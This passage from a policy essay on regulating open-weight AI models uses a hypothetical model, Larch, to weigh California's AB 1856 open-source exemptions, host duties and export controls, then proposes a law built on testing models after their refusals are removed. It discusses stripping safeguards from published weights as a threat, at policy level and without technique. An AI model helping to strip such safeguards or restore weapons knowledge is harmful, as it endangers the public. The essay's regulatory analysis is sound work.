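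The Digital Age Assurance Act, AB 1043, passed in 2025 and takes effect in January 2027. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856* (2026) explains that under the Act, a parent sets up a child's phone or computer, and the device then signals to app developers which of four age brackets the user belongs to, without identifying the child. Apple and Microsoft can build such a signal fairly easily. Volunteers who maintain a version of Linux, the free operating system, may have no user accounts to attach it to. The Act also seemed to make people responsible even if they had only contributed code to somebody else's program.

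Open-source developers protested, and AB 1856 amended the Act in September 2026. The new text (GovBuddy, *AB 1856*, 2026) applies to operating systems with an account setup feature. It excludes anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify the software". It also excludes software components that aren't offered to consumers as separate apps. The Act used to define a developer as anyone who "owns, maintains, or controls" an app, as Neowin reports, and now defines one as someone who owns the app or controls its hosting in an app store. EFF welcomed the relief for open-source developers but still opposed the age checks.

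The legislature thus corrected a badly aimed duty before it took effect, which is a good argument for a long delay between passing a law and enforcing it. The correction took little formal debate. CalMatters' *AB 1856* (2026) lists five committee and floor discussions between April and August, lasting about 32 minutes in total.

Copying the exemption into a law on dangerous models would be a mistake. Because it depends on the licence, Larch's developer could escape every duty by publishing the weights under open terms, which is when the risk is greatest. The exemption makes more sense for age signals, because other companies can still supply them and a Linux laptop without one endangers few people. The EU AI Act's open-source exemption is better designed. It lifts only some duties, as the law firm Cooley notes in its guide *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), and it does not cover models with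 systemic risk.

Slater's principle is more useful than the statute's wording, because a developer's knowledge and control change over a model's life. Before Larch's developer publishes the weights, it controls them completely and knows that somebody will try to remove the model's refusals, so the law can reasonably impose strict duties on it. After publication it controls very little, so its duties should shrink to watching for dangerous copies, warning others and learning from what it finds.

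AB 1856 also has a useful provision that treats an app developer as knowing a user's age once it receives an age signal, even if the developer deliberately ignores the signal. A law could likewise treat Larch's developer as knowing about a dangerous copy once it had received a credible report. The company would then gain nothing by ignoring reports, and it would not have to search the whole internet for dangerous copies.

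### Could hosts and exporters do the work instead?

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) wants the government to review open and closed models alike and ban those that fail. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon would enforce the ban. MacCarthy responds to the objection that anyone can strip an open model's safeguards by saying that people can strip a closed model's safeguards too, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. Like Amodei's testing proposal, the review would answer the objection only if the reviewers removed a model's refusals before testing it.

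California will use hosts in a similar way from January 2027, when its rule on marking images begins to apply to them. But NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, has pointed out that people can keep sharing weights they have already downloaded. Cloud companies could do more about a model as large as Larch, which hardly anyone can run at home. They would have to inspect what their customers run, however, and a hospital might object.

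It is also unclear how carefully hosts should check. War on the Rocks suggests that Congress start extending software liability to the distribution of AI models, but acknowledges that it will be hard to divide responsibility between host and developer. A vague duty could lead hosts to delete every model advertised as uncensored, including the novelist's. So the law should require hosts to act only when a notice identifies a danger on the statutory list.

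Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish weights, so export controls work only at the right chokepoints. The controls can be blunt even for closed models. Under the June order against Anthropic, the company needed a licence to give any foreigner access. It could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

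An American rule of January 2025 controlled the export of some model weights but exempted published ones, as the law firm WilmerHale noted. Anyone who privately improved an open model came under the rule only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Both the hobbyist and the rival that spent $40 million on Larch would have stayed below that threshold. The government withdrew the rule later in 2025. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes a new rule on remote access to advanced chips, posted in November 2026.

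To control published weights, a government would have to act before publication, and China may be moving that way. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging approach in which developers release basic models freely, the state reviews the most advanced ones, and the most sensitive stay in the country. Under the October draft, companies must already register exports of the listed technologies, including licences to foreigners, while the government decides what to restrict. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) interprets this as a way to collect data for the final decision. A safety regulator could use registration for the same purpose.

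Export rules have weaknesses as a substitute for a duty to make safeguards survive modification. Just Security argues that they would make developers check who their users are, which would end open access, and would do little about domestic misuse, which involves no export. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that people will get around any single point of control, and recommends several layers of control.

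### A combined law applied to Larch

The most promising combination would put the main duty on the original developer before release, with lighter duties on others:

1. The statute lists mass-casualty attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and has no catch-all clause.
2. Testers remove the model's refusals and measure how much it would help with such an attack. A public body sets the test and the limit, and the developer may not publish the weights if the model exceeds the limit.
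3. The same body also tests how much harmless help the protection has cost, using questions from people such as doctors and chemistry teachers, and publishes the result.
4. The developer chooses the method of protection but may not make other behaviours harder to change than that method requires.
5. Anyone who knowingly raises a published model above the limit must register and add protection. Hosts must remove a dangerous copy once they receive a specific notice.
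6. The law expires after three years unless the legislature renews it.

Cyberattacks would need a separate rule, because a limit on capability would weaken defenders as well as attackers. Leaving cyberattacks off this list is a serious omission, but adding them could harm companies like Hugging Face more than their attackers.

| Larch's behaviour | What the developer must do | What a modifier may do |
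|---|---|---|
| Refusal to help with nerve agents | Keep the model's help below the limit even after someone removes the refusal | Remove the refusal, but not restore dangerous knowledge without registering and adding protection |
| Refusal to write explicit fiction | Nothing | Remove it without telling anyone |
| Balanced answers on abortion | Nothing | Retrain the model to argue for either side |

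Under this law, people could remove even the nerve-agent refusal, because the protection would come from the chemistry missing from Larch. The hobbyist's $5,000 version would be legal and, if the tests were good, not very dangerous. The fifth provision is the weak point, because someone who secretly trained that chemistry back into Larch would be breaking the law, but probably nobody would notice.

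The developer would still decide how to handle pesticide questions that fall within the limit. If it trained Larch to refuse them, a toxicology teacher could undo that training. If it filtered pesticides out of the training data, the third provision would reveal the loss but not reverse it. A legislature could also set a maximum loss, but regulators would then decide how much chemistry knowledge a private company's product must contain.

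The company could also leave subjects unrelated to weapons, such as abortion drugs, out of Larch's training data. The fourth provision would not clearly forbid this, because the developer would be choosing what to teach Larch rather than locking a behaviour. A modifier who noticed the gap could train Larch on suitable data to fill it.

The law also would not require the developer to publish Larch. If the developer kept the model closed, the novelist could change the fiction refusal only as far as its API and terms of use allowed. Most people who use an open model never fine-tune it, so they would get the developer's answers on abortion whatever rights the statute gave them. Lawmakers could change that only by prescribing the answers.
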